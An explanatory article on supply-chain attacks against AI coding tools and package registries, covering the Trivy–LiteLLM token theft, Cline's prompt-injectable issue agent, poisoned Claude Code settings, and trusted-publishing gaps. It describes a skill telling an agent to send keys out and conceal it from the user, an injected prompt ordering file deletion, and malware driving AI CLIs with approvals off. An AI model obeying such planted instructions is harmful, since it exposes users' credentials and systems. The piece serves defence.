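# Supply-chain attacks on AI development tools: stolen tokens, malicious skills and models, and how to defend against them

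## What AI development tools run, and whom they trust

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with something the victims install or depend on. The attacker's code then arrives in a routine update from a publisher they already use. The best-known older cases are the Russian compromise of the network-management software SolarWinds in 2020 and the North Korean compromise of the telephone software 3CX in 2023. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) reports that most of the far-reaching cases Google tracked in 2025 and early 2026 began in code repositories, shared libraries and developer tools.

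AI tools for writing software give attackers more opportunities than most developer tools do. The main tool is the coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cline, which is an AI model that can read files, run commands and change code. Developers add extensions, libraries and other models from people they have never met, and whoever controls one of these can put code or written instructions on every machine that has it.

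### The contents of one laptop

Suppose a developer at a small software company uses Cursor, a code editor based on Microsoft's VS Code, with a dozen extensions from a store (a site that distributes add-ons for an editor or agent). The developer's coding agent has a few skills, which are folders of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. It also has two MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data to an agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The project depends on several hundred packages from the registries PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript), which are public sites from which package managers download software. Because the company uses models from several AI providers, the developer runs a model gateway such as LiteLLM, which passes requests to the providers and stores the keys for them. The developer has also downloaded a model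 from Hugging Face, a model hub (a site that hosts models, datasets and their code).

| Item | Who can change it | How a change arrives | What it runs as | Credentials within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor extension | The publisher, or anyone with the publisher's account or token | Usually an automatic update | The developer's user account | Keys in project files and the home folder, clipboard contents |
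| Coding agent | The vendor; for its settings and instructions, anyone who can change the repository | Automatic update, or the next download of the project's files | The developer's account, with whatever approval prompts the developer has left on | Its own login to the AI provider, and any file that its commands can open |
| Skill | The author, or whoever controls the store listing | Download or copy | The agent's permissions | The same as the agent |
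| MCP server | The author; for a remote server, the operator at any moment | Package update, or a silent change at the operator's end | The developer's account if local | The tokens that the developer gave it; local files too if it runs on the laptop |
| Package | Its maintainers, and the maintainers of everything it depends on | The next install that allows a newer version | The developer's account | Environment variables and files |
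| Model gateway | Its maintainers and those of its dependencies | New package or container image | The account that starts it, sometimes an administrator's | The keys for every AI provider behind it |
| Downloaded model | The account that owns the model's name on the hub | The next download of the latest version | Nothing if the file holds only numbers; the developer's account if loading it runs code | None, or everything the developer can read |

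Nearly everything in the table runs with the developer's own permissions. Desktop operating systems protect one user's files from other users, but they do much less to protect one program's files from the same user's other programs. An extension that only colours brackets can therefore read the same private keys as the terminal. The agent is a partial exception because it can ask for approval before it runs a command. However, that prompt only covers actions the model proposes, and gives no protection if someone has tampered with the agent program itself.

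Ownership of a model's name can also change without notice. In September 2025, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks registered the names of deleted or transferred models on Hugging Face and uploaded their own models under those names. The technique worked against Google's and Microsoft's cloud AI platforms, and thousands of open-source projects were vulnerable to it, according to Google Cloud Community's *Navigating Emerging Threats in the Cloud Native Software Supply Chain*.

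An inventory of what AI development tools run should also include files that people rarely think of as installed software. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) sorts what a coding agent relies on into four groups: what executes (project files that start commands), what instructs (standing guidance for the agent), what connects (settings for tools and outside services) and what extends (extensions). Its samples come from VirusTotal, Google's service for scanning suspicious files. One was an editor task file in a folder that posed as a coding challenge. An editor reads such a file when the user opens the folder, and this one caused an attacker's code to be downloaded and run. No security engine flagged it for several days after its submission on 19 March. Two settings files for Claude Code replaced the address of Anthropic's servers with that of an unknown reseller, so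 that prompts and source code would pass through the reseller's machines. Some people may have chosen that arrangement to get cheap access. The article promotes Google's own scanner and gives no figure for how common any of these files are, but its samples do show that plain text and settings files can act as malware without ordinary scanners detecting them.

### The credentials an attacker is looking for

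A developer's machine holds several kinds of credential, and they differ in what a thief can do with them and for how long.

- An API key identifies a paying account to a service, such as an AI provider. It usually works until somebody revokes it, and the owner pays for whatever the holder does.
- An access token gives its holder access to a service, often for particular actions only. Some last minutes. A personal access token on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code, can last for months or longer.
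- A refresh token is a long-lived token used to obtain new short-lived access tokens. A thief who has one can keep renewing access after each short token runs out.
- A publish token allows its holder to upload new versions of a package. Its theft turns one victim into a source of infection for everyone who installs that package.
- An SSH key is a pair of files, one public and one private. The private file proves its owner's identity to servers and to code-hosting sites, and by default it never expires.

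Anyone who holds one of these credentials can generally use it without a password or second factor, even if the company uses single sign-on. On GitHub, Vanderlee and Carrera explain, single sign-on can check who the developer is when they create or authorise a token or key, but it cannot check again each time somebody uses that credential from a command line. A token's lifetime therefore matters a great deal. A build system's token that expires in minutes is far less useful to a thief than a personal one that works all year.

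Attackers now have more to gain. Criminals resell access to other people's AI accounts, a trade known as LLMjacking, and the account owner gets the bill. *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Google has seen losses above $100,000 a day in individual cases and up to $1 million before discovery. In one case the thieves sent more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. Stolen credentials are also a major problem beyond AI accounts. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that identity compromise underpinned 83% of the compromises in its findings for the second half of 2025.

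### One release, from source code to user

Suppose that the maintainers of one of the MCP servers on this laptop fix a bug and release a new version.

The change starts on a maintainer's computer, and the maintainer is often the easiest target. In March 2026 attackers used social engineering (deceiving a person) to take over the account of a maintainer of axios, a JavaScript library with more than 100 million downloads a week. They published versions with a malicious extra dependency. Those versions were gone from npm within three hours, yet Google went on to help affected customers in at least 15 industries and 13 countries, Vanderlee and Carrera write. Other attackers earn the maintainer's trust, as in the XZ Utils case of 2024, where a helpful contributor worked on a compression tool for years before adding a backdoor. A coding agent can also add an attacker's code without being asked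 to. In one reported case an agent co-wrote a change that added a malicious package made by North Korean hackers to a legitimate cryptocurrency-trading project.

The change goes from the maintainer's computer to a repository, where a build pipeline, also called CI/CD, runs automated jobs that test, build and publish the software. These jobs need secrets, and outsiders can sometimes run their own code where those secrets are available. GitHub's `pull_request_target` trigger starts a job when anyone proposes a change, and the job has access to the project's secrets and write permissions. If the job then runs the outsider's code, the outsider gets the same access. TeamPCP, a criminal group that Google tracks as UNC6780, used this method in some of its attacks on PyPI, npm and Docker Hub, a registry for packaged server software, between February and May 2026.

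Pipelines also run steps that other people wrote. In May 2026, attackers moved the version labels of one such step, `actions-cool/issues-helper`, to a commit whose code could read the memory of the pipeline's worker process, as Robert recounts on a personal engineering blog. In another campaign that month, Megalodon, attackers planted their own jobs in 5,561 public repositories. They stole data that the pipelines could access: environment variables, credential files, SSH keys, files that give access to a Kubernetes server cluster, and the short-lived identity tokens that a pipeline presents to other services.

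The next step is the upload to the registry. An attacker with a publish token can skip the earlier steps and upload from anywhere, leaving the public source code untouched. If a maintainer's recovery email address uses an expired domain, an attacker can also buy the domain, request a password reset and take over the account.

Attackers can also replace the file on its way to the user. From June to December 2025, one group controlled hosting infrastructure that served updates for Notepad++, a text editor. Google considers attacks on a vendor's own update channel rare, and most recent ones were espionage against chosen targets.

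Finally, a package manager on the user's machine picks a version that the project's rules allow, often the newest, and installs it. For years npm also ran a package's install scripts, so malware could start before the developer had used the package. Version 12 of npm, released in July 2026, turned those scripts off by default. A malicious package can still run its code later, when the developer's program loads it.

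A library can also become dangerous after a clean install. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* describes libraries that fetch part of their behaviour from a server while they run. As long as the server returns something harmless, reviews and scans find nothing. When the attacker changes the response, every installed copy can turn malicious at once, with no new release to inspect.

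### Why AI tools attract these attacks

Developers were attractive targets even before coding agents existed, because they hold keys and install a lot of software. AI tools put more keys in one place. A model gateway holds the keys for every provider a company uses, which probably helps to explain why attackers targeted LiteLLM and got malicious versions released in March 2026 and again in October. Automatic updates can then install a malicious version without the attacker having to lure each victim. In October a tampered copy of the official Claude Code extension appeared in Cursor's store and added an SSH key to the machines it ran on, according to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026).

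An agent may carry out instructions it reads in a paragraph of English, using the user's permissions and all its tools, whereas a conventional program treats the paragraph as data. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found a skill whose instructions directed the agent to send API keys, tokens and configuration files to an outside address. The instructions described this as "maintenance" and advised against mentioning it to the user. The skill had gone almost two months without a detection. Stores such as ClawHub distribute skills the way npm distributes code, so one author's paragraph can reach many agents.

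### Tampering, vulnerabilities and prompt injection

News reports often conflate three problems that need different remedies. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker changes what the user installs or loads. A vulnerability is a mistake in genuine software that an attacker can exploit. Prompt injection hides instructions in content that a model reads, such as a web page, bug report or code comment, and can work even when the program is genuine and has no coding errors.

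Google's quarterly update of 16 November 2026 describes how a North Korean group it calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE tampered with Claude Code's settings. The group posed as recruiters to people at cryptocurrency firms and lured them to fake meeting pages, where a script presented as a diagnostic tool gave the group its initial access. The attackers then edited `.claude/settings.json`, a file that Claude Code reads when it starts, in the firms' private repositories, so that the next session downloaded a backdoor. *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (EconoTimes, 2026) also describes the attack. Cornelißen points out that it required no flaw in Claude Code. The settings file can contain hooks, which are commands that run at set points, such as the start of a session, and the product's documentation describes it as a file for teams to share through the repository.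 Anyone who can write to the repository can therefore run a command on the machine of each colleague who opens the project in Claude Code. Google has not said which kind of hook the attackers used.

The same update covers CVE-2026-40217, a vulnerability in LiteLLM that lets an attacker run code inside the gateway. Google describes a route from a restricted user key to full administrator credentials, but according to the project's own security notice, the attacker already needs administrator access in the default configuration. Google has not explained how the attackers got around that requirement. Versions 1.83.11 and later contain the fix.

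Upgrading fixes a vulnerability, but in a supply-chain attack the upgrade itself may contain the malicious code, so advice to "always install the latest version" can backfire. Prompt injection has no corrected version to install, but it helps to limit what the agent can read and do when it encounters hostile text. Real incidents can combine these problems. The data-stealing skill is a supply-chain attack that consists only of text, and an injected instruction in a pull request can expose the token used to start the next round of tampering.

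### The attacks of 2025

Three attacks in the summer and autumn of 2025 illustrated most of these elements. In July, an attacker used an over-privileged GitHub token to add a prompt to the VS Code extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, instructing the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped the prompt in an official release, and the company says only a syntax error kept it from working.

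In August attackers stole the publish token for Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects, through a flawed pipeline job and used it to publish malicious versions. The install script checked the victim's machine for AI command-line tools, including Claude Code, Gemini and Amazon Q, and ran them with permission prompts switched off to search for keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It then posted the stolen data in public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts. The AI tools were genuine, so checking them would not have prevented the attack.

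Shai-Hulud, the npm worm of September 2025, spread without an attacker having to pick each new target. It stole publish tokens from the machines it reached and used them to release infected versions of the victims' own packages, which then infected more machines. SANS, a security training organisation, attributes the worm's success to weaknesses in how GitHub's pipelines handle proposed changes, which let a single malicious commit compromise a project. SANS also warns against the common mistake of conflating Shai-Hulud with TeamPCP, a separate group with its own history that turned to software supply chains only in February 2026.

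### What Google and Amazon have found

TeamPCP's malware gives the clearest evidence that attackers have deliberately started targeting AI tools. The group's first credential stealer, SANDCLOCK, used in March and April 2026, took cloud and developer credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Its successor, DUSTMAKER, followed within weeks, in April. Google told The Hacker News that only DUSTMAKER contains techniques against AI assistants (*Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026).

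DUSTMAKER is a main subject of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 8 September. Lojo (2026) reports in *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* that it hides files in the project folders that Claude Code, Cursor and VS Code use, with settings that direct those tools to run malicious setup commands. It also takes identity tokens from the memory of GitHub's build machines and uses them to publish packages with valid provenance attestations, which are signed statements of which source code and build pipeline produced a file. Its scripts open with comments about nuclear weapons and biological toxins, which Google thinks are meant to make AI-based scanners refuse to read further. This judgement about intent does not establish how often a scanner was fooled.

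The group sells the AI credentials it collects to other criminals. Coker (2026) reports in *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* that Google expects imitators because the malware is now public. Google also found a server with a dashboard for managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. Google thinks AI assistants have likely led developers to look less closely at the packages they add. This is plausible given how quickly agents add dependencies, but Google inferred it rather than measuring it.

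Amazon's report, published on 29 July and corrected on 11 August, covers ordinary JavaScript libraries, not AI tools. It attributes four npm compromises to one North Korean group with medium confidence: typo-crypto in March 2025, debug and chalk in September 2025, and axios in March 2026. Amazon bases the link on shared methods, reused code and the servers the malware contacted. The group's first attempt drew few downloads and looks like a rehearsal. Amazon quotes an estimate from the security company Wiz that the debug and chalk attack reached roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours.

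Amazon says AI has changed attackers' methods. Attackers can now generate thousands of lines of well-documented code around a backdoor, so sloppy writing no longer gives malware away. They also register package names that AI assistants have invented, a practice called slopsquatting, and wait for a developer or an agent to follow the bad recommendation. In July, Amazon described prompt injection against AI code reviewers mostly as something it expected to increase. Six weeks later, Google described malware already in circulation that tried to deter AI scanners.

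The axios compromise connects the two companies' findings. Google attributes that compromise to MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, the group it later caught editing Claude Code settings inside cryptocurrency firms. If both attributions are correct, hackers who spent a year learning to poison npm packages had moved on to tampering with coding agents' settings by November 2026.

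## Protecting the tokens that publish releases

In March 2026 TeamPCP, the criminal group behind the credential stealer SANDCLOCK, used a stolen publish token to put malware into LiteLLM. The group had taken the token from LiteLLM's build pipeline through a tampered security scanner, and it had broken into the scanner's pipeline the month before.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The scanner was Trivy, an open-source program from Aqua Security that searches software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically in their pipelines. In late February the attackers found a misconfigured workflow (GitHub's name for a file that defines pipeline jobs) in Trivy's repository. Akamai (2026) identifies the mistake as an unsafe use of the `pull_request_target` trigger, which exposes a project's secrets to jobs that outsiders start. The attackers used this workflow to obtain a personal access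 token with wide privileges.

The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) acknowledges that the attackers kept access through credentials that still worked. The team also did not revoke everything at once, according to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026). The replacement took a few days, during which the attackers could have used an old token to read the new secrets as the team created them.

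On 19 March, at about 17:43 UTC, the attackers used the access they still had to move 76 of the 77 version tags of `trivy-action` and all seven tags of `setup-trivy`. Projects add these ready-made steps to their GitHub workflows to run or install the scanner. A tag is a label, usually a version number, that points to one commit, a saved state of a project's files. Workflows that used one of the moved tags then fetched a commit with a malicious script in it. The attackers also used one of Trivy's service accounts to publish a malicious release of the scanner itself, version 0.69.4.

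The attackers copied the author, dates and message of the original commit for each tag, so the project's history looked normal at a glance. Their script collected secrets before running the real scan, so users saw the output they expected. On GitHub's own machines, it read secrets directly from the memory of the process that runs the jobs. A closer look at the commits would have exposed the forgery, because GitHub had signed the originals but not the replacements, and a commit dated 2021 had a parent from March 2026. However, GitHub's release page showed an "Immutable" badge beside each poisoned tag. Aqua suspects that the attackers moved the tags first and then published immutable releases, which locked the tags to the malicious commits.

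Aqua says it contained the attack at 20:38 UTC that evening, but warns that people could still have fetched a malicious `trivy-action` until 05:40 the next morning. On 22 March the attackers published two more malicious versions of Trivy as Docker images.

LiteLLM's pipeline ran one of these tampered scanners. *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive Dholakia and chief technology officer Jaff, lists three causes: all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, that environment held long-lived credentials for PyPI and other registries, and the pipeline fetched Trivy without pinning it to a specific version. The scanner could therefore read the publish token, which it didn't need. Dholakia and Jaff describe the scanner only as a compromised Trivy package. LiteLLM used CircleCI rather than GitHub's pipeline service, so the bad copy may have been the scanner program or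 a Docker image rather than a moved GitHub tag.

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers bypassed the official pipeline and uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI. They uploaded 1.82.8 the same way soon afterwards. LiteLLM's investigators found no malicious code in the main branch on GitHub, so reviewing only the public source would not have revealed the attack. That afternoon, Coopersmith (2026) reported the compromise in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, a message to a security mailing list that was already discussing Trivy.

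### Why version 1.82.8 ran at every Python start

Both versions contained a program that searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and keys to server clusters. In 1.82.7, the attackers put it in `proxy_server.py`, part of the gateway's server code, so it ran only when a program loaded that file. In 1.82.8, they kept this copy and added a second file, `litellm_init.pth`, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

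Each time Python starts, it reads the files in its installed-packages folder whose names end in `.pth`. These files normally list extra folders where Python should look for code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with `import`. The stealer therefore ran whenever any Python program started in the same environment, including a test run, a code formatter or the package installer itself. It ran even for developers who had installed LiteLLM as a dependency of something else and had never used it.

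Callum McMahon found the malware in version 1.82.8 and reported it to PyPI. Willison (2026) links to McMahon's record of that morning, which shows that Anthropic's Claude helped confirm the malicious file in an isolated container and suggested whom to contact at PyPI.

LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because its makers list an exact version of every dependency. People who ran a plain install command, or whose agent framework or MCP server accepted any recent version of LiteLLM, didn't have this protection.

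### How long the malicious versions were available

LiteLLM estimates that the compromised releases were available for about 40 minutes. Using PyPI's public download data, Daniel Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes (summarised in Willison, 2026). PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), however, gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads.

PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI quarantined the package itself and received its first malware report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, when a 40-minute window would already have closed. Its download count is also consistent with the longer window. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, and 119,000 downloads over 152 minutes is roughly 780 a minute, or about 46% of the normal rate. That matches PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50% of installs fetched the newest version. PyPI's window, counted from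 10:39 UTC, closed at about 13:11.

A wider time window is safer for an audit. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check for the bad versions, which PyPI had deleted by 16:00. Company mirrors and local caches can keep supplying a file after the registry has withdrawn it. The download count includes many automated installs, so it does not show how many organisations lost credentials.

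Hnyk also found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM had version rules that would have let in a malicious release. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, the same campaign reached Telnyx, a Python library for telephone services. PyPI took 3 hours 42 minutes to quarantine the malicious Telnyx versions.

### Cline's issue-handling agent

In the Cline case, attackers got in through an AI agent. On 21 December 2025, the makers of Cline, a coding agent, added a workflow in which Claude read each new issue (a public bug report or request) on the project's GitHub page and wrote a first response. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands while handling it. *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan, explains that the workflow inserted the issue's title directly into Claude's instructions. A title containing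 instructions could therefore make Claude run a stranger's code, as it did every time in Khan's tests on a copy of the repository.

That code could not change the repository or read the publish tokens, but it could write to the project's cache, where GitHub keeps files from earlier jobs so that later jobs run faster. Cline's nightly release job used the same cache and had access to the tokens. An attacker could replace cached files with altered ones and wait for the release job to load them. The nightly tokens could also publish normal releases, because the extension stores tie a token to a publisher, npm ties one to a package, and Cline used the same publisher and package for both kinds of release.

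Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times without an answer. He published it on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. Someone else had probably exploited it by then. Khan had noticed odd failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, like those his own testing tool leaves behind.

While replacing its credentials, Cline deleted the wrong npm token. Its staff then checked npm's management page for the organisation and saw no active tokens, but the page did not show the exposed one, according to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026). On 10 February an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to have npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline that still worked. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked everything.

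On 17 February an attacker used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The main program was byte-for-byte identical to the previous release, but the attacker had added one script that installed the open-source AI agent OpenClaw on the user's machine during installation. Cline took about eight hours to publish a clean version and revoke the token. It considers the effect on users low, since OpenClaw is legitimate software and the attacker took no user data. But those users had not asked for the agent, and the attacker could have used the same token to publish a credential stealer.

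StepSecurity noticed two warning signs in version 2.3.0. Someone had published it by hand, and it lacked the provenance attestation of Cline's normal releases. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* points out that Cline had already set up trusted publishing, but the attacker did not need to defeat it because npm still accepted the old token.

### Bitwarden's command-line program

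Two months later, a tampered pipeline step led to a malicious release of the password manager Bitwarden. On 22 April 2026 attackers compromised a GitHub step from the security company Checkmarx that Bitwarden used in its release pipeline. Sophos reports that the attackers then published a malicious version, 2026.4.0, of Bitwarden's command-line program on npm, where it has more than 70,000 downloads a week. The malicious version stayed up for about 90 minutes. According to a comment on the Bitwarden forum, 334 users installed it. Bitwarden (2026) found no evidence that the attackers had reached its production systems or the passwords in users' vaults. Robert observes that Bitwarden, a customer of the compromised step, had itself become a distributor of malicious code. Similar malware in Checkmarx's own tools also collected the configuration files of Claude and other AI assistants.

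### Removing stored publish tokens

If a project keeps no publish token in its pipeline, a tampered scanner can't steal one from it. Maintainers can start by listing the tokens on the registry's account pages, in the pipeline service's settings, and in configuration files on their own computers. They should revoke any that have no current use. npm also lets a package's owners block all publishing by token, which would have made Cline's forgotten token useless.

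After revoking a token, a maintainer should confirm that the registry now refuses that exact token, since a dashboard may not list everything. Cline adopted this rule after its mistake. The Trivy case shows why a team should revoke all its old credentials before creating new ones when an attacker may still have access, even if releases stop for a day.

npm has been withdrawing its riskiest tokens. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) scheduled limits on token lifetimes for October 2025 and the end of npm's older "classic" tokens for that November. GitHub owns npm, and it plans to stop tokens that skip the second factor from publishing directly in January 2027.

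For projects that cannot give up tokens yet, GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes a more limited kind, introduced in September. An automated job can use one to submit a new version, but a maintainer must approve the release with two-factor authentication before users can install it. The maintainer can approve it only after npm has finished scanning the package for malware. A thief could still use the token to move labels like "latest", which npm follows when a user does not specify a version. The thief could point that label to an old release with known vulnerabilities.

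### Pinning pipeline components by hash

Pinning a component means fixing exactly which version the pipeline uses. Most GitHub workflows name a third-party step by its tag, for example `trivy-action` at version 0.34.0. The tag is only a pointer stored in the step's repository, and anyone with enough permission there can point it to a different commit without changing the user's workflow file. On 19 March, thousands of lines of configuration could have stayed the same while the code they referred to became malicious.

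A commit hash, by contrast, depends on the commit's contents. Git, the system that records a project's history, computes it from the commit's files, parent commit, author, dates and message. If an attacker changes one character in a script, the hash changes. Attackers have no practical way to build a second commit with the same hash, so a workflow that names the full hash either gets the code the workflow's author chose or fails.

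```
uses: aquasecurity/trivy-action@<version tag>         (owner can move it)
uses: aquasecurity/trivy-action@<40-character hash>   (always the same commit)
```

Aqua now recommends full hashes and calls them the only reliable protection against moved tags. It gives two explanations for why one tag, 0.35.0, survived. The first is that GitHub's immutable releases feature protected it. The second is that the tag already pointed to the code the attackers based their forgeries on, so moving it would have achieved little and might have drawn attention. The second explanation weakens the case for relying on immutable releases, as do the badges beside the poisoned tags.

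Developers can pin packages and downloaded programs the same way, using a checksum of the file as the hash. PyPI recommends a lock file that lists every dependency with its version and checksum. It warns that the common command `pip freeze` records only names and versions. If LiteLLM's copy of Trivy arrived as a package or Docker image, LiteLLM needed this kind of pin.

A pinned step receives no security fixes until someone updates the hash, and if the pinned commit is malicious, the step keeps running it until the hash is changed. A pinned step may also fetch an unpinned program while it runs. On GitHub, a commit from somebody's fork (their own copy of a project) can be reachable under the original project's name, which Khan used in his demonstration against Cline, so whoever adds a hash should check that it belongs to a release of the real project. PyPI recommends Zizmor, a free tool that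 finds unpinned steps and other unsafe settings in GitHub workflows.

### Keeping scanners and agents away from release secrets

A vulnerability scanner needs to read the project's code but doesn't need permission to publish releases. LiteLLM's pipeline gave its scanner both kinds of access because every step ran in the same environment. After the attack, Dholakia and Jaff announced four isolated environments, one each for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. The first release from the new pipeline, 1.83.0, followed on 30 March.

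Separating jobs does not protect publishing tokens if the jobs share something an attacker can write to. Cline's issue-handling and release workflows were in different files and had different permissions, but they shared a cache. Cline has since removed caching from every workflow that handles publishing credentials, which makes builds slower, and has removed the AI workflows entirely. It plans to give any future agent like this read-only tools and no shell. Its post-mortem compares the old arrangement to giving every GitHub user a shell on the project's machines.

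*Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) reports that since June 2026, GitHub's default settings have let a job that an outsider can trigger read the cache but not write to it. This makes it harder to plant altered files for a later release job, but it does not help if the outsider's code runs in the release job itself.

A project can also separate building from publishing. One job installs dependencies, compiles the code and saves the finished package. A second job, the only one with permission to publish, uploads that package in as few steps as possible. A malicious dependency in the first job can still alter the package, but it cannot take the publishing credential and use it for later releases.

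Aqua's own products provide some evidence that separation helps. The company builds its commercial version of Trivy outside GitHub, with different secrets and signing systems, and takes in open-source changes only after a delay and a review. It reports that the malicious release never entered that version. This is Aqua's own account, and the attackers did get into other parts of the company. On 22 March they made some of its internal repositories public.

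### How trusted publishing works

With trusted publishing, a project can publish from its pipeline without storing a token there. PyPI and npm both support it. The maintainer first tells the registry which repository and which workflow file may publish the package, and may add further conditions. After that, each release takes five steps:

1. The release job asks the pipeline service, for example GitHub, for an identity token. The workflow must explicitly give the job permission to do this.
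2. GitHub creates a token that states which repository, workflow and branch the job belongs to, and signs it. The job cannot alter these details without breaking the signature.
3. The job sends the identity token to the registry.
4. The registry checks GitHub's signature and compares the details with what the maintainer registered.
5. If they match, the registry returns a publish token for that package. The job uploads the release, and the token expires within minutes.

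This kind of signed identity is called OpenID Connect, or OIDC. Datadog Security Labs describe the maintainer's registration as a policy that sets who may publish what to npm, and from where. An old identity token or publish token that a thief copies from a log no longer works.

Trusted publishing would probably have stopped the March attack on LiteLLM if the Trivy scanner had also run outside the release job. The tampered scanner would have found no PyPI token to steal, and the attackers could not have uploaded packages later from their own machine. Both LiteLLM and Telnyx adopted trusted publishing afterwards. LiteLLM had to move its releases from CircleCI to GitHub's pipelines because PyPI supports trusted publishing only from GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState. npm has supported it from CircleCI since April 2026.

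Until September 2026, npm allowed only one trusted publishing configuration per package, so some projects had a reason to keep a long-lived token for test releases. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced the end of that limit. Adoption of trusted publishing is still uneven, and InfoQ (2026) notes that GitHub has made milder protections automatic but left trusted and staged publishing optional.

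### Where trusted publishing fails

The registry checks which job is trying to publish, but it cannot check whether that job is running only the code its maintainers intended. In May 2026 attackers planted altered files in the cache of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and its release workflow loaded them. According to SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for build security, the attackers' code then read the job's identity token from the machine's memory and published 84 malicious packages directly to npm, bypassing the workflow's rules about when to publish. The token's short life gave no protection because the malware used it at once. Such code has fewer ways into a release job that loads no cache and runs very few third-party steps.

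Attackers used a different weakness against Red Hat on 1 June. They took over a maintainer's account and pushed a counterfeit release workflow to temporary branches, which are side copies of the project's code. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) reports that they published more than 30 packages containing a credential-stealing worm without touching the protected main branch. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* explains that npm by default checks the repository and the workflow's filename but not the branch. The counterfeit file had the same name as the real one, and anyone who can push a branch can name a workflow file this way.

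Maintainers can close this gap with a GitHub environment, a named set of rules for a job. They add the environment's name to the registry's configuration, then set GitHub to restrict that environment to the main branch or require a person to approve each run. PyPI recommends requiring approval. This works best when the person who started the release cannot approve it, because otherwise an attacker with one maintainer's account could approve their own upload.

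The flaw that became public in October 2026 was in npm's own checks. The security company Bloom Security found that npm recorded a trusted repository by its owner's name and its own name. GitHub also gives every repository and owner a permanent number and includes both numbers in the identity token, but npm ignored them. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) explains that if a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted a repository, anyone could create a new one under the old name, add a workflow with the right filename and publish releases of the maintainer's package without stealing anything. Bloom carried out the whole attack on one of its own packages.

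Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million monthly downloads in total, or several hundred each on average. The flaw applied only if the trusted repository had never published a version of the package, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). After a first release, npm stored the permanent number. The typical victim would have been a maintainer who set up trusted publishing, never used it, and later moved the project. GitHub also blocks the reuse of some popular repositories' names, and Bloom left those out of its count.

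BoostSecurity had raised the same general worry in an earlier article, *Sleeper Squats*, which warned that npm, RubyGems and crates.io all ask maintainers to type in repository names. BoostSecurity could not establish whether the registries converted those names to permanent numbers. Bloom's work resolved that question for npm.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June and does not know whether anyone exploited it. GitHub announced its fix on 2 October. A new trusted configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the project publishes with it, and the first release ties it to the permanent number. npm also refuses identity tokens from jobs triggered by an issue comment, as it already did for `pull_request_target`. GitHub has not made clear whether it also tied every configuration that had published before the change to the permanent number. A maintainer who has renamed or moved a repository can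 remove this uncertainty by deleting the old configuration, creating a new one and publishing a release with it within 48 hours.

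## Signing releases and checking what a signature proves

With trusted publishing, a registry accepts a release only from an approved build job. People who install the release can check its digital signature wherever they downloaded the file, but malware can pass that check. On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed version 1.107.0, which stole credentials from the machines that ran it.

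### From a file to a signature

A publisher who signs releases has a private key, which must stay secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. Signing and checking take four steps:

1. The publisher's signing program computes a hash of the release, often with SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a number of 256 bits. As with a commit hash, any change to the file changes the number.
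2. The program combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, a short string.
3. The publisher distributes the file with its signature, and makes the public key available separately.
4. The user's program computes the hash again from the downloaded file, then tests the signature against that hash and the public key.

RSA, an older signature scheme, has the simplest arithmetic. Suppose the publisher picks the prime numbers 3 and 11 and multiplies them to get n = 33. The public key is n together with e = 3. The private key is d = 7, which works because e × d = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. If the hash of the release is 4, the signature is the remainder when 4⁷ is divided by 33, which is 16. To check the signature, the user raises it to the power e and divides by n. The remainder of 16³ divided by 33 is 4, which matches the hash. If an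 attacker alters the file so that its hash becomes 5, the old signature no longer matches, and the attacker needs d to make a new one.

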